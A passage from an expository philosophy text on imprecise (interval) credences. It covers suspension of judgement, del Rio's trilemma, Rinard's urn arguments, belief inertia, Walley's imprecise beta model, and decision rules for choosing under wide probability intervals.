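Hájek later discussed "skeptical agnostics", whose interval for God's existence runs from 0 to some higher number, and held that rationality permits such an interval. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, replies that such agnostics are dogmatic, because conditioning can never raise the lower end above 0. Duncan is not a believer, but says that a booming voice from above followed by the parting of a sea might change his mind. He also points out that someone with a lower probability of 0 would pay nothing for a bet on God's existence, whatever the prize. Refusing to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million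 if God exists seems irrational. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies agnosticism with an interval that reaches 0.

### Friedman's argument from conjunctions and disjunctions

A simpler idea is that suspension is a sharp credence somewhere in the middle of the scale, with belief above it and disbelief below. In the lottery with one extra winning ticket, a credence of exactly 0.5 is too narrow a definition, but a band such as 0.1 to 0.9 looks more promising. Jane Friedman's *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013) argues that no such band is wide enough. Del Rio reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

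1. A person with no evidence for or against an ordinary claim may suspend judgement on it.
2. If she has no evidence about any of several unrelated claims, she has none about whether all of them are true (their conjunction) or whether at least one is (their disjunction).
3. She may therefore suspend on each claim, on the conjunction and on the disjunction.
4. The band must include all the credences she would then have.

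Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each of ten claims and treats them as independent. Her credence that all ten are true is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. Her credence that all ten are false is the same, so her credence that at least one is true is about 0.999. Both numbers fall outside a band from 0.1 to 0.9. Four claims are enough to get outside that band, since the two credences are then about 0.06 and 0.94. A wider band also fails with enough claims, so the band must include every credence strictly between 0 and 1.

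Ranges run into the same problem. The table assumes that each function in the credal set treats the ten claims as independent.

| Credence in each claim | All ten are true | At least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| [0.2, 0.8] | 0.0000001 to 0.11 | 0.89 to 0.9999999 |
| [0, 0.8] | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.9999999 |
| [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If a person assigns the interval [0.2, 0.8] to each of the ten claims, she must be at least 89% confident that at least one is true and at most 11% confident that they all are. Neither of these ranges overlaps with the original interval, even though [0.2, 0.8] seems a reasonable way to represent neutrality about a single claim. Van Fraassen's type of interval, such as [0, 0.8], does better because the lower end remains 0 for both compound claims, but it still fails for denials. Only the interval from 0 to 1 stays the same for denials,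 conjunctions and disjunctions.

Friedman also argued that even the band of all credences strictly between 0 and 1 is too narrow to include every credence compatible with suspending judgment. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths. A person cannot give each a positive credence, because the total would exceed 1, so she must give some lengths a credence of 0 even if she has no evidence about the table. If she may still suspend judgment on whether the table has a particular one of those lengths, then she can suspend judgment on a claim while giving it a credence of 0.

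*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio 2022) gives two reasons to reject this further argument. One is that the evidence does not require a credence of 0 in any particular length, since it permits a positive credence in any one length if the person adjusts her other credences. So her other credences, not her evidence, rule out suspending judgment on a particular length.

"No evidence" also covers two different situations. In del Rio's examples, Philo has a ticket but doesn't know what it is for, or even whether it belongs to a lottery. Sophie knows that hers is one of uncountably many tickets in a lottery with a single winner. Neither has evidence that favours their own ticket, but Sophie knows a great deal about the possibilities, and this knowledge forces her credence down to 0. Suspending judgement is natural for Philo but much less so for Sophie, who could not be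 more confident that her ticket will lose.

A sharp Bayesian could also use the distinction between evidence and other attitudes against the argument from ten claims. The evidence may permit suspending judgment on the disjunction, but credences of 0.5 in ten independent claims do not obviously do so. Someone about to toss ten fair coins has those credences, and few people would call her neutral about whether at least one will land heads. Friedman's argument therefore requires a case in which it is clearly reasonable to suspend judgment on all the claims at once.

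### Del Rio's trilemma

Del Rio's Mystery Urn is such a case. A person knows only that an urn contains one or more marbles and nothing else, and that each marble is blue or red. She doesn't know how many marbles there are or how they were chosen. It seems reasonable for her to suspend judgment about whether any given marble is blue, whether all of them are, and whether some are. If there are ten marbles, "all are blue" is the conjunction of ten claims about individual marbles, and "some are blue" is their disjunction.

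The marbles come from one urn, so their colours may not be independent. If the person treats every possible proportion of blue as equally likely, as in the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, her credence that ten marbles are all blue is 1/11, or about 0.09, not 0.001. If she is certain that all the marbles are the same colour, her credence that they are all blue can be 0.5 however many there are. Del Rio replies that the person has no evidence about how the colours are connected, so her credal set should include some probability functions that treat them as independent.

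With those functions in the set, the interval for "all the marbles are blue" has to reach 0. A lower end of 0.0001, for example, would be too high. If there are fourteen marbles, a function that gives each one a 0.5 probability of being blue, independently of the others, gives a probability of about 0.00006 that all of them are blue. More marbles would make the probability even lower, and the person doesn't know how many there are, so no lower end above 0 is low enough. By the same reasoning, the interval for "some of the marbles are blue" has to reach 1.

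Del Rio uses the urn to argue against every account on which a person's credences alone determine what she believes, disbelieves and suspends on. Such accounts have three options, and each has a cost:

- They can hold that belief requires a credence of 1, which leaves every other sharp credence above 0 for suspension. People then believe very little.
- They can allow belief with a credence below 1 and count intervals that reach 0 or 1 as suspension. This makes some obvious comparisons of confidence impossible.
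- They can allow belief with a credence below 1 and not count those intervals as suspension. A person then cannot suspend on all the claims about the Mystery Urn.

Requiring a credence of 1 for belief has serious problems. A person who holds one ticket in a fair raffle with a million tickets and one winner should have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose. It seems reasonable for her to believe that it will lose, but on this view she suspends judgement. Conditioning also never lowers a credence of 1, so she could never rationally give up a belief by learning something. And one of the main reasons for introducing credences was that people are more confident of some of their beliefs than of others, which is impossible if all beliefs have a credence of 1.

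Daniel Greco tries to reduce this drawback by letting credences vary with a person's purposes. When he is deciding when to go to lunch, he has a credence of 1 that his computer shows the right time, but his credence is lower if somebody offers him a penny to bet his life on it. Del Rio is not persuaded, since he would refuse the bet and still believe that it was 5:26 pm. Refusing a terrible bet doesn't seem to require suspending judgement about the time.

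### Whether an interval from 0 to 1 is suspension

The option of counting intervals that reach 0 or 1 as suspension matters most for comparing ranges with refusals. It would make the vacuous interval, which runs from 0 to 1, the fullest form of suspension, and many defenders of ranges think of it that way. Kaplan, for example, holds that a person with no evidence about a hypothesis should "rule out no confidence" in it. Del Rio raises two problems.

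Suppose a person has the vacuous interval for each of two unrelated claims, and also for "both are true" and "at least one is true". She should be more confident that at least one is true, because that follows from both being true but not the other way round. If she had to bet, she would know which to choose. But the two intervals are identical, so they don't reflect this difference. A unanimous vote of her committee doesn't reflect it either, because some function gives "at least one is true" a probability of 0, and must then give "both are true" 0 as well, so that function ranks them equally.

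The defender of ranges can repair this in two ways. She can leave out the endpoints, so that every function gives each claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and the ties disappear. Or she can say that a person is more confident of one claim than another if some functions give it a higher probability and none gives it a lower one. Both changes are fairly minor. The Ellsberg urn showed that a credal set contains information that its intervals leave out, so identical intervals were never a good reason to deny that a person is more confident of one claim than another.

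The other problem, which builds on an argument by Rinard, is more difficult. A person should clearly be more confident that "the book on my desk will still be there in one second" than that "some of the marbles in the Mystery Urn are blue". Suppose her credence in the claim about the book is 0.9999. If her interval for the claim about the marbles runs from 0 to 1, some functions in her credal set give that claim a higher probability, such as 0.99995, while others give it a lower one, so she does not count as more confident about the book. Leaving out the endpoints doesn't help, because it removes only 0 and 1. The weaker rule fails too, because many functions give the claim about the marbles the higher probability.

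A defender of ranges could accept this result and say that a person who knows nothing about the urn has no basis for comparing it with anything. That reply is consistent but hard to accept, because the person still knows that books stay on desks from one second to the next.

### Replies to the trilemma

Del Rio also argues that a person is always more confident of what she believes than of what she suspends judgment on. Thomas Kelly and an anonymous referee objected, using lotteries as a counterexample. Some philosophers think nobody should believe a ticket will lose on statistical grounds alone, however good the odds. On their view, a person might suspend judgment on whether her ticket will lose while believing something a friend told her, even though she is slightly more confident that the ticket will lose.

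Del Rio replies by restricting the principle to ideally rational people. He suggests that if statistics alone never justify a belief, an ideal person would have a credence about the ticket but would neither believe that it will lose nor suspend judgment. This conflicts with the lottery with one extra winning ticket, where it seemed plausible that a person who knows only the odds should suspend judgment, so the objection has some force against the general principle. But it doesn't help defend the vacuous interval in the case of the book and the marbles, because that comparison is obvious without any principle.

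Hájek and the philosopher Scott Sturgeon allow the thresholds for belief and suspension to change with the context, so neither holds that credences alone determine what a person believes. Del Rio argues that this doesn't help them, because on both accounts an interval from 0 to 1 counts as suspension in every context, and a credence below 1 counts as belief in some contexts. The comparison between the marbles and the book is a problem in any of those contexts. Sturgeon's account is further from the ones del Rio targets, because Sturgeon thinks many cases of suspension involve no credence at all. On his account, suspension and a probability gap could occur together.

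On higher-order accounts, suspending judgment consists in how a person views her evidence rather than in her credence about the claim. Avnur (2020) says in *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief?* that an agnostic should hold that the evidence doesn't sufficiently indicate either answer. Raleigh (2021) argues in *Suspending is Believing* that suspending on a question involves believing, roughly, that one cannot yet tell what the answer is.

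Higher-order accounts can explain why ten coins seem different from ten mysterious claims. A person about to toss ten fair coins has excellent evidence that at least one will land heads, so she has no reason to suspend judgment. If she knows nothing about ten unrelated claims, she can think that her evidence doesn't settle whether at least one is true, even though a sharp Bayesian would assign a credence of 0.999 in both cases. These accounts also avoid the trilemma, because they don't use a person's credence in a claim to determine whether she suspends judgment on it.

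A sharp Bayesian can accept a higher-order account, but she would then be in the uncomfortable position of having a credence of 0.999 that at least one of the ten claims is true while thinking that her evidence doesn't indicate whether any is. Carr's view allows for this, since a person can rely on a number and doubt that it is the one her evidence supports. Joyce and Kaplan would see this as another case of claiming more than the evidence supports. Higher-order accounts also seem to require anyone who is neutral about a claim to have a view about evidence, which a young child wondering whether it will snow may not have.

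Del Rio's conclusion leaves several possibilities open. Philosophers could stop talking about belief and suspension and talk only about credences. They could say that credences and something else together determine a person's attitudes. Or they could treat suspension as a basic attitude that exists alongside credences, in which case believing one claim and suspending on another could help make a person more confident of the first. The last two possibilities allow two people to have the same credal interval for a claim when only one of them suspends on it.

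### Suspending on a comparison

Suspension of judgement is the only one of the five states that could describe the person whose interval for extinction before 2100 is 0.1% to 20%. She has considered the question, so she is not an innocent, and she has a credence, so she has no probability gap. Her interval isn't vacuous, because it excludes most values, and she isn't withholding it, because she has told people what it is.

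A wide probability interval may accompany suspension of judgment, but it isn't the same thing. Someone can suspend judgment about whether a lottery ticket will win while assigning a precise probability to its winning. It's also possible to have a wide interval without suspending judgment. Everyone on this person's committee thinks that humanity will probably survive to 2100, with probabilities from 80% to 99.9%. With that interval, she might reasonably believe that humanity will survive, or she might think that her evidence is too poor for a belief either way.

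She does suspend judgment on a different question, whether extinction is more likely than the 5% chance of drawing the white ball in the earlier example. She has considered this comparison, and her committee is split on it. If her credence is indeterminate in Levi's sense, no hidden number settles the matter. Her neutrality about the comparison is part of having this credal set, so it cannot conflict with having one. It requires only that her interval for extinction include values on both sides of 5%, not that the interval be vacuous.

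She also suspends judgment when comparing extinction with any other chance between 0.1% and 20%, but she can still make comparisons outside that range. She thinks extinction is less likely than a fair coin landing heads, and much less likely than the book staying on the desk for another second. With the vacuous interval, she would have no settled view about either comparison. With a probability gap, she would have no credence in extinction to compare with anything. If somebody asked her to compare extinction with the coin, she might work out an answer, but she would be forming a credence rather than reporting one she already had.

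## What a wide interval says and how it responds to evidence

A person with even a wide credal interval is committed to a good deal. Suppose a planetary scientist has the interval [0.01, 0.6] for the claim that there was once life on Mars. Her colleague has a probability gap, meaning he has thought about the question but formed no degree of confidence. Neither could honestly give a single number.

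Unlike her colleague, the scientist rejects some values. All the members of her committee put the probability that Mars had life between 0.01 and 0.6, so she disagrees with an enthusiast who says 0.8 and a sceptic who says one in a million. She can also compare the claim with known chances. She is less confident that Mars had life than that a fair die will land on something other than six (a chance of 5/6), and more confident of it than of drawing the ace of spades twice in a row from a full pack (1/2704).

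Her interval also limits her credences in related claims. Her interval for "Mars never had life" must be [0.4, 0.99]. Her credence that Mars had life which left fossils cannot exceed 0.6, and her credence that there was life somewhere beyond Earth cannot be below 0.01. Limits apply even if she has no idea how two claims are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that, for two claims X and Y with sharp credences, the probability of "X and Y" is at most that of the less probable claim and at least p(X) + p(Y) − 1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that a planned mission will bring back rock samples. A committee member who gives life on Mars 0.6 must then give "Mars had life and the samples come back" at least 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.6.

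Finally, she has a rule for learning from evidence. Before a rover reports its results, she can work out what she would think after each possible report by conditioning every function in her credal set on that report. Her colleague cannot use this rule, because it divides one credence by another and he has no credences about Mars. He can form a credence after the report arrives, but nothing in his earlier state of mind determines what it should be.

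All these commitments hold even if the credal set only partly describes what the scientist thinks, which is how Walley regarded most such models. She might have a settled view about whether life on Mars is more likely than an event with a 30% chance, even though her interval doesn't show it. Either way, she still rules out the values outside the interval.

### The credal set behind the interval

The interval summarizes the credal set, and two people can have the same intervals but different opinions. Suppose an urn holds 100 marbles, and all anyone knows is that between 1 and 60 are red. One person will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Her interval is [0.01, 0.6] for the claim that the first marble is red (A) and also for the claim that the second one is (B). She also holds that A and B are exactly equally likely, since both marbles come from the same urn, so every probability function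 in her set gives them the same probability.

Another person will draw one marble from each of two such urns, which different people filled. A is the claim that the marble from the first urn is red, and B is the claim that the marble from the second is red. His interval for each is also [0.01, 0.6], but some members of his committee give A 0.6 and B 0.01, and others do the reverse, so he does not judge how A and B compare. Suppose each person has a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and somebody offers to exchange it for a ticket on B plus a dollar. The first person should accept, because the exchange adds a dollar and gives up nothing. The second has no settled view, because some members of his committee consider the exchange excellent and others consider it terrible.

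Two claims can have the same interval even when a person is more confident of one of them. Suppose somebody knows nothing about an urn's contents, and her interval for "the first marble is red" is the open interval (0, 1), which excludes 0 and 1. Her interval for "the first two marbles are both red" can also be (0, 1), although every function in her set gives this claim a lower probability than the first. This is possible only because the interval has no lowest value. If it had one, the function that gave the first claim that value would give the second claim a lower one, and the intervals would differ.

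### The GREEN and MYSTERY urns

Del Rio's comparison between the book and the Mystery Urn builds on an earlier argument. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes two urns, GREEN and MYSTERY. GREEN contains only green marbles. A person named Candace has no information about the colours of the marbles in MYSTERY. Someone will draw one marble from each urn. Joyce, Kaplan and Walley all imply that Candace should have the vacuous interval for the claim that the marble from MYSTERY is green.

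Rinard argues that Candace should be certain, or nearly so, that the marble from GREEN will be green, and nowhere near certain that the marble from MYSTERY will be. She should therefore be more confident about GREEN, and it would be odd for her not to prefer a gift of $10,000 if the GREEN marble is green to the same gift if the MYSTERY marble is. She counts as more confident only if every probability function in her set gives green from GREEN a higher probability than green from MYSTERY. So no function in the set can give "the MYSTERY marble is green" a probability of 1, and her interval cannot be [0, 1].

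Rinard argues that switching to the open interval (0, 1), which excludes 1, doesn't solve the problem. The example is a third urn, GREENEXCEPT, which holds 999,999 green marbles and one white one. Candace should have a credence of 0.999999 that a marble from this urn will be green, and she should be more confident of this than of getting green from MYSTERY. But the open interval for MYSTERY contains 0.9999999 and infinitely many other values above 0.999999. The weaker comparison rule from the discussion of the book and the marbles doesn't help either, because some members of her committee are more confident of getting green from MYSTERY than from GREENEXCEPT.

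Rinard concedes that the argument depends on requiring unanimity, but doubts that any alternative would save the vacuous interval. So for comparisons with known chances, the vacuous interval is no more useful than a probability gap.

Having no evidence is itself a reason to be far from certain, and this excludes the functions that assign probabilities near 0 or 1. That is an objection to one argument for the vacuous interval, which is that without evidence nothing excludes any function. Another argument is that Candace cannot rule out any proportion of green marbles in MYSTERY. Rinard replies that leaving out the functions that give "green" 0.9999999 does not rule out an urn with that proportion of green marbles. To rule it out, Candace would need a credence of 0 that the urn has that proportion. Joyce himself accepts that a credence can be exactly 0.5 when the chance is unknown, as with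 the coin from the bag in which the biases cancelled out.

The argument does not determine where Candace's interval should end. If GREENEXCEPT had fewer marbles, such as a thousand or a hundred, with one still white, at some vague point it would stop being clear that she should be more confident of getting green from it than from MYSTERY. Using the minimal interpretation of intervals, Rinard therefore offers [0.00001, 0.99999] as one accurate description of Candace's attitude and [0.000011, 0.99998] as a slightly more specific one.

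### Why a vacuous interval never narrows

Belief inertia, which Levi discussed in 1980, is a separate problem for the vacuous interval. In Rinard's example, either all the marbles in an urn are green (H1) or exactly one tenth of them are (H2). A person with no other information has the vacuous interval for H1. She then draws a green marble, E, which was certain if H1 is true and had a chance of 1/10 if H2 is. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the rule of conditioning, gives each function's new credence in H1:

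p(H1 | E) = p(E | H1) p(H1) / [p(E | H1) p(H1) + p(E | H2) p(H2)]

A committee member whose old credence in H1 was x now has a credence of x / (0.1 + 0.9x). A member who started at 0.5 moves up to 0.91, and one who started at 1/11 moves up to 0.5, but members who started at 0 or 1 stay there. Because the formula is continuous, every value in between is the new credence of some member who started lower. The interval is therefore still [0, 1], even though every member except those at 0 and 1 has become more confident of H1.

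Her interval also stays at [0, 1] after the next green marble, and would still be there after four billion of them. Removing 0 and 1 from the interval makes no difference, since updating also maps (0, 1) onto itself. Yet a single marble of another colour would take her from [0, 1] to a credence of 0 in H1, because drawing one is impossible if H1 is true. In this example, only proof can change a vacuous interval, however strong the other evidence is.

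This is easier to see with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Each green marble has a likelihood ratio of 10, so three together have a ratio of 1,000 and nine have a ratio of a billion.

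| Interval for H1 at the start | After one green marble | After three | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.01, 0.6] | [0.09, 0.94] | [0.91, 0.999] | All values above 0.9999 |
| [0.01, 0.99] | [0.09, 0.999] | [0.91, 0.99999] | All values above 0.9999 |
| [0.000001, 0.999999] | [0.00001, 0.9999999] | [0.001, 0.999999999] | All values above 0.999 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A person can therefore be extremely unsure and still learn. If she starts with the interval [0.01, 0.99], she has almost no opinion about H1, but three green marbles make her at least 91% confident of it. The evidence never brings the odds of her committee members closer together, though. The odds at the top of her interval are 9,801 times the odds at the bottom, both at the start and after nine marbles. The interval narrows because very different high odds correspond to similar probabilities. Odds of 1,000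 to 1 and 100,000 to 1, for example, are both credences above 0.99. Evidence short of proof cannot move an end that is at 0 or 1. The interval [0, 0.6] can still narrow towards 0 if the evidence favours H2, but neither end of [0, 1] can move.

The first row of the table also shows that an interval can widen before it narrows. After one green marble, [0.01, 0.6] becomes [0.09, 0.94]. Evidence that favoured H2 by the same ratio would have narrowed the original interval to about [0.001, 0.13], so this is not dilation, in which an interval widens whichever way the evidence turns out.

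The lower end of a person's interval determines how much evidence she needs to become confident. Somebody whose interval starts at 0.01 needs three green marbles to become 91% confident, and somebody whose interval starts at 0.000001 needs seven. If a person's evidence doesn't favour one lower end over the other, it doesn't settle how many green marbles should convince her.

### A coin with an unknown bias

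In Rinard's example, every member of the committee agrees on how strongly a green marble supports H1. Learning about a coin of unknown bias is harder, because there are many possible biases and the members can disagree about how much a few tosses should change their minds. Joyce considers a person who knows nothing about the coin, so her interval for heads is (0, 1). After she sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her interval for heads on the next toss is still (0, 1), because some members of her committee began with such strong opinions that the tosses hardly affect them.

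Joyce accepts this result, but he suggests two restrictions for people who don't. No function may completely rule out any range of biases, and every function must start with a credence in heads between two fixed limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that these restrictions are not enough. Whatever results the person sees, for every value between the limits, some permitted function ends up with that credence in heads.

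The Beta(a,b) distributions from the discussion of resilience show why. Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(5100,900) starts with a credence in heads of 0.85 and gives every range of biases some probability, so it meets both restrictions. After 500 heads and 500 tails it becomes Beta(5600,1400), which has a credence in heads of 0.8. A person who has seen a thousand tosses of an apparently fair coin therefore still has 0.8 in her interval. Other functions that change as slowly keep 0.2 in it, and some would barely change even after a million tosses.

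Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio between a and b would let the person learn, but this doesn't work as stated. If neither parameter may be more than nine times the other, Beta(5100,900) is still allowed, and so is a distribution with both parameters a thousand times larger. The ratio only determines the probability a function starts with. The amount of evidence needed to change that probability depends on the sum of a and b, so the limit should be on the sum.

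### Walley's imprecise beta model

Walley's model fixes that sum. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers someone who wants to predict the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. For two outcomes, success and failure, his credal set contains every distribution of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)). The number s is the same for all of them, and t can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. A function's credence in success on the first draw is t, so the interval for the first draw is (0, 1). After k successes in n draws, the credence in success on the next draw is:

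(k + st) / (n + s)

With s = 2 and 7 successes in 10 draws, this is (7 + 2t)/12. It approaches 7/12 as t gets close to 0 and 9/12 as t gets close to 1, which gives an interval of about [0.58, 0.75]. The interval's width is s/(n + s), so it shrinks as the draws accumulate, whatever their results. After 500 successes in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501.

The version for more than two outcomes, the imprecise Dirichlet model, also avoids a problem with the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how the outcomes are classified. In an example of Walley's that Lee works through for a statistics package, one of six marbles drawn so far is red. With s = 2, the interval for red on the next draw is [0.125, 0.375], however a person classifies the other colours. If she had used a sharp credence and treated every mixture of colours as equally likely, her credence in red would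 be 0.25 if she distinguished only "red" and "not red", but 0.2 if she listed four colours. Walley thought that inferences should not depend on such choices.

The model avoids inertia because its functions give different probabilities for the first draw but share an assumption about how draws are related. Each function is updated as if s draws had already been observed, so none can change as slowly in response to new evidence as Beta(5100,900). This assumption is substantial. With s = 2, every function gives a probability of at most 1/3 that the first two draws will have different results, while for a fair coin the probability is 1/2. A person who knew nothing about the process would have no reason to accept that limit. Lecture notes from North Carolina State University (2022) describe the set as "almost vacuous"; a completely vacuous set would not allow learning.

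The choice of s is also hard to justify from the evidence. The same 7 successes in 10 draws give [0.64, 0.73] if s is 1 and [0.35, 0.85] if s is 10. The model does badly with general claims too. A beta distribution spreads credence smoothly over the possible biases, so any exact bias gets a credence of 0, including the one on which every draw is a success. After four billion green marbles, a person who follows the model is almost certain that the next one will be green, but her credence that the urn contains only green marbles is still 0.

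A more practical limitation arises when evidence can be mistaken. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance (2009)* considers a person who cannot observe what she wants to know, such as a patient's health, and has to rely on something else, such as a medical test. It identifies a condition on the test under which she learns nothing if she starts from near-ignorance.

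Suppose ten patients test positive for a disease, and the test sometimes gives false positives. Some functions in Walley's set start with a probability close to 1 that hardly anyone has the disease. If doctors could observe the disease directly, even one case would force these functions to change, because a case is impossible if nobody has the disease. But ten positive tests are possible even if nobody has it, since they could all be false positives. However many patients test positive, some function started with a probability of disease so close to 0 that it remains close to 0, so the lower probability that the next patient has the disease stays at 0. If the test also gives false negatives, the upper probability stays at 1 for the same reason. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), concluded that the result raises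 "serious doubts" about using near-ignorance in real applications. This seems fair, since few observations are completely free of error.

### Remedies for belief inertia

The argument for belief inertia assumes that a person starts with the vacuous interval, that she conditions each function in her credal set separately, and that she has learned nothing if her interval stays the same. Joyce accepts the assumptions and the conclusion. He writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some earlier view about how the data should change one's beliefs.

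This is plausible for a mysterious coin, but Vallinder argues that the problem would affect nearly every claim. Joyce wants a credal set to contain every function compatible with the evidence. Before a person has any evidence, almost every function qualifies, so she should have a vacuous interval for every claim that logic leaves open. She would then keep that interval unless her evidence proved or refuted the claim. Vallinder gives the example of a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, a very hot curry, a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that he will have it tonight is clearly too low and 0.9 clearly too high, but Joyce's view would exclude neither. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia could make a person's beliefs depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after she got the evidence.

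Walley and Rinard both avoid starting with the vacuous interval, for different reasons. Walley accepted that a person who starts with it keeps it as evidence comes in, but he regarded complete ignorance as trivial and of little practical use. He recommended starting with a nearly vacuous interval. Rinard thinks the vacuous interval is wrong even for somebody with no evidence, as the urns were meant to show. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets.

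If the person starts anywhere else, her evidence doesn't determine where. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that those who adopted ranges because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence must therefore either keep a range that new evidence can't narrow or go beyond what the evidence supports. Vallinder prefers to admit that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective. A defender of ranges can then object only that sharp credences go further beyond the evidence than necessary. This is a weaker case for ranges than Joyce's, but it is easier to defend. Somebody who starts with [0.01, 0.99] for H1 has assumed something without evidence, though much less than somebody who starts with 0.5.

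Another approach is to change the rule for learning. Vallinder discusses a rule that discards any function that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. In Rinard's example, a threshold of 0.5 removes every function whose credence in H1 was below 4/9, and a single green marble takes the person from [0, 1] to [0.89, 1]. With a threshold of 0.2, the same marble takes her to [0.56, 1]. So her new interval depends heavily on the choice of threshold, when the evidence should determine it. The order in which she learns things can also affect her final credences, and she may lose her whole credal set. Every function that treats a coin as fair gives any exact sequence of 100 tosses a probability of less than one in a billion billion billion, so the rule would discard all of these functions whichever sequence she saw.

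The philosopher Sarah Moss also rejects the idea that rational requirements apply separately to each probability function in a credal set. If they apply to the set as a whole, a person may be required to narrow their interval after a thousand tosses, even though conditioning each function would not narrow it. This view blocks the derivation but, unlike conditioning, doesn't determine how much the interval should narrow.

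Weights offer a way to learn without narrowing the interval. Vallinder suggests that after 500 heads and 500 tails, the functions near 0.5 could have much more weight than those near 0.8, even if the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Lyon, who treats weights as degrees of membership in the credal set, counts a change in the weights as learning. But he finds that if a person starts with equal weights on every value, conditioning leaves them equal. To learn this way, she has to start with unequal weights, and any choice of them would be partly arbitrary.

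Lyon concludes that if the character of a credence should match the character of the evidence, a person with no evidence should have no credence at all. On this view, a vacuous interval poorly describes what ought to be a probability gap, and inertia does not arise because there is no credence to be inert. The drawback is that a probability gap does not come with the rule for learning that the planetary scientist had and her colleague lacked. If the first marble from MYSTERY is green, Walley's model with s = 2 gives Candace an interval from 1/3 to 1 for the next one. With a probability gap, she would have to form a credence about the next marble from scratch.

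## Choosing with a wide interval and choosing without probabilities

Suppose a precaution involves a sure loss of c but prevents a loss of 100 that would otherwise happen with probability p. The numbers measure value, so a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1. One person has the credal interval [0.001, 0.2] for the loss of 100, and another assigns it no probability. Both have to decide whether to take the precaution.

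Taking it has an expected value of −c, whatever p is, and declining has an expected value of −100p. Taking it is therefore better if p > c/100. The action threshold is c/100, the probability at which the two options have the same expected value.

| Cost | Action threshold | Expected value of taking | Expected value of declining | The committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | −0.05 | −20 to −0.1 | All favour the precaution |
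| 2 | 2% | −2 | −20 to −0.1 | Divided |
| 30 | 30% | −30 | −20 to −0.1 | All oppose it |

Even this wide interval settles the choice if the precaution costs less than 0.1 or more than 20. At prices in between, the committee members disagree, so the person needs another rule.

### Rules that can permit several options

Some rules exclude the options that the credal set clearly counts against and permit all the others. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares three of them:

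- Interval dominance excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.
- Maximality, which Walley defended, excludes an option only if some one alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the credal set.
- E-admissibility, which I. J. Good proposed and Levi defended, excludes an option unless it has the highest expected value under at least one function.

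If the precaution costs 2, all three rules permit both taking it and declining it. Maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the person could also decline the precaution and buy an insurance policy that costs 1 and pays 4 if the loss happens, or take a half-measure that costs 1.1 and halves the loss.

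| Option | Expected value if p is 0.001 | Expected value if p is 0.2 | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −2 | −2 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Decline | −0.1 | −20 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Take the half-measure | −1.15 | −11.1 | Permits | Permits | Excludes |
| Decline and insure | −1.1 | −20.2 | Permits | Excludes | Excludes |

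No committee member thinks the insurance is worth more than 0.8, so they all prefer declining without it. Interval dominance doesn't rule out declining with insurance, because it compares the options' ranges of expected value, which overlap, instead of comparing the options under one probability function at a time. But it is faster than maximality. With 100 options, it requires 200 calculations of a highest or lowest expected value, while maximality requires 9,900. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance to discard the worst options before applying a stricter rule.

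The half-measure is better than the full precaution if p is below 1.8%, and better than declining if p is above 2.2%. Maximality permits it because no single alternative beats it under every function. E-admissibility excludes it because no value of p makes it the best of the three. Troffaes gives an argument for excluding such options. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide between the full precaution and declining, her expected value is −1 − 50p, which is 0.1 higher than the half-measure's whatever p is.

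Andreas Mogensen still thinks maximality may be the better rule. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), he objects that E-admissibility doesn't decide which options are permitted only by how a person ranks them in pairs. It permits the half-measure if the only alternative is the full precaution or if the only alternative is declining, but not if both are available. This objection seems weaker than the one about the coin toss, because whether an option is best depends on what else is available. Mogensen also argues that E-admissibility cannot allow the common choices in the Ellsberg urn, but this doesn't apply to Levi's version, which lets a person use a different function for each choice.

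### Rules that pick one option

Other rules nearly always select a single option. Gamma-maximin, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended, requires choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. At a cost of 2, the lowest expected values are −2 for taking the precaution and −20 for declining, so the person must take the precaution. Gamma-maximax, the optimistic counterpart, compares the highest expected values instead. These are −2 and −0.1, so she must decline.

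The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which Konek adapts to score ranges. The rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the lowest and the rest on the highest. If the precaution costs 2, a person who follows the rule takes it when the weight on the lowest value is above about 0.095, so even a fairly optimistic person would take it.

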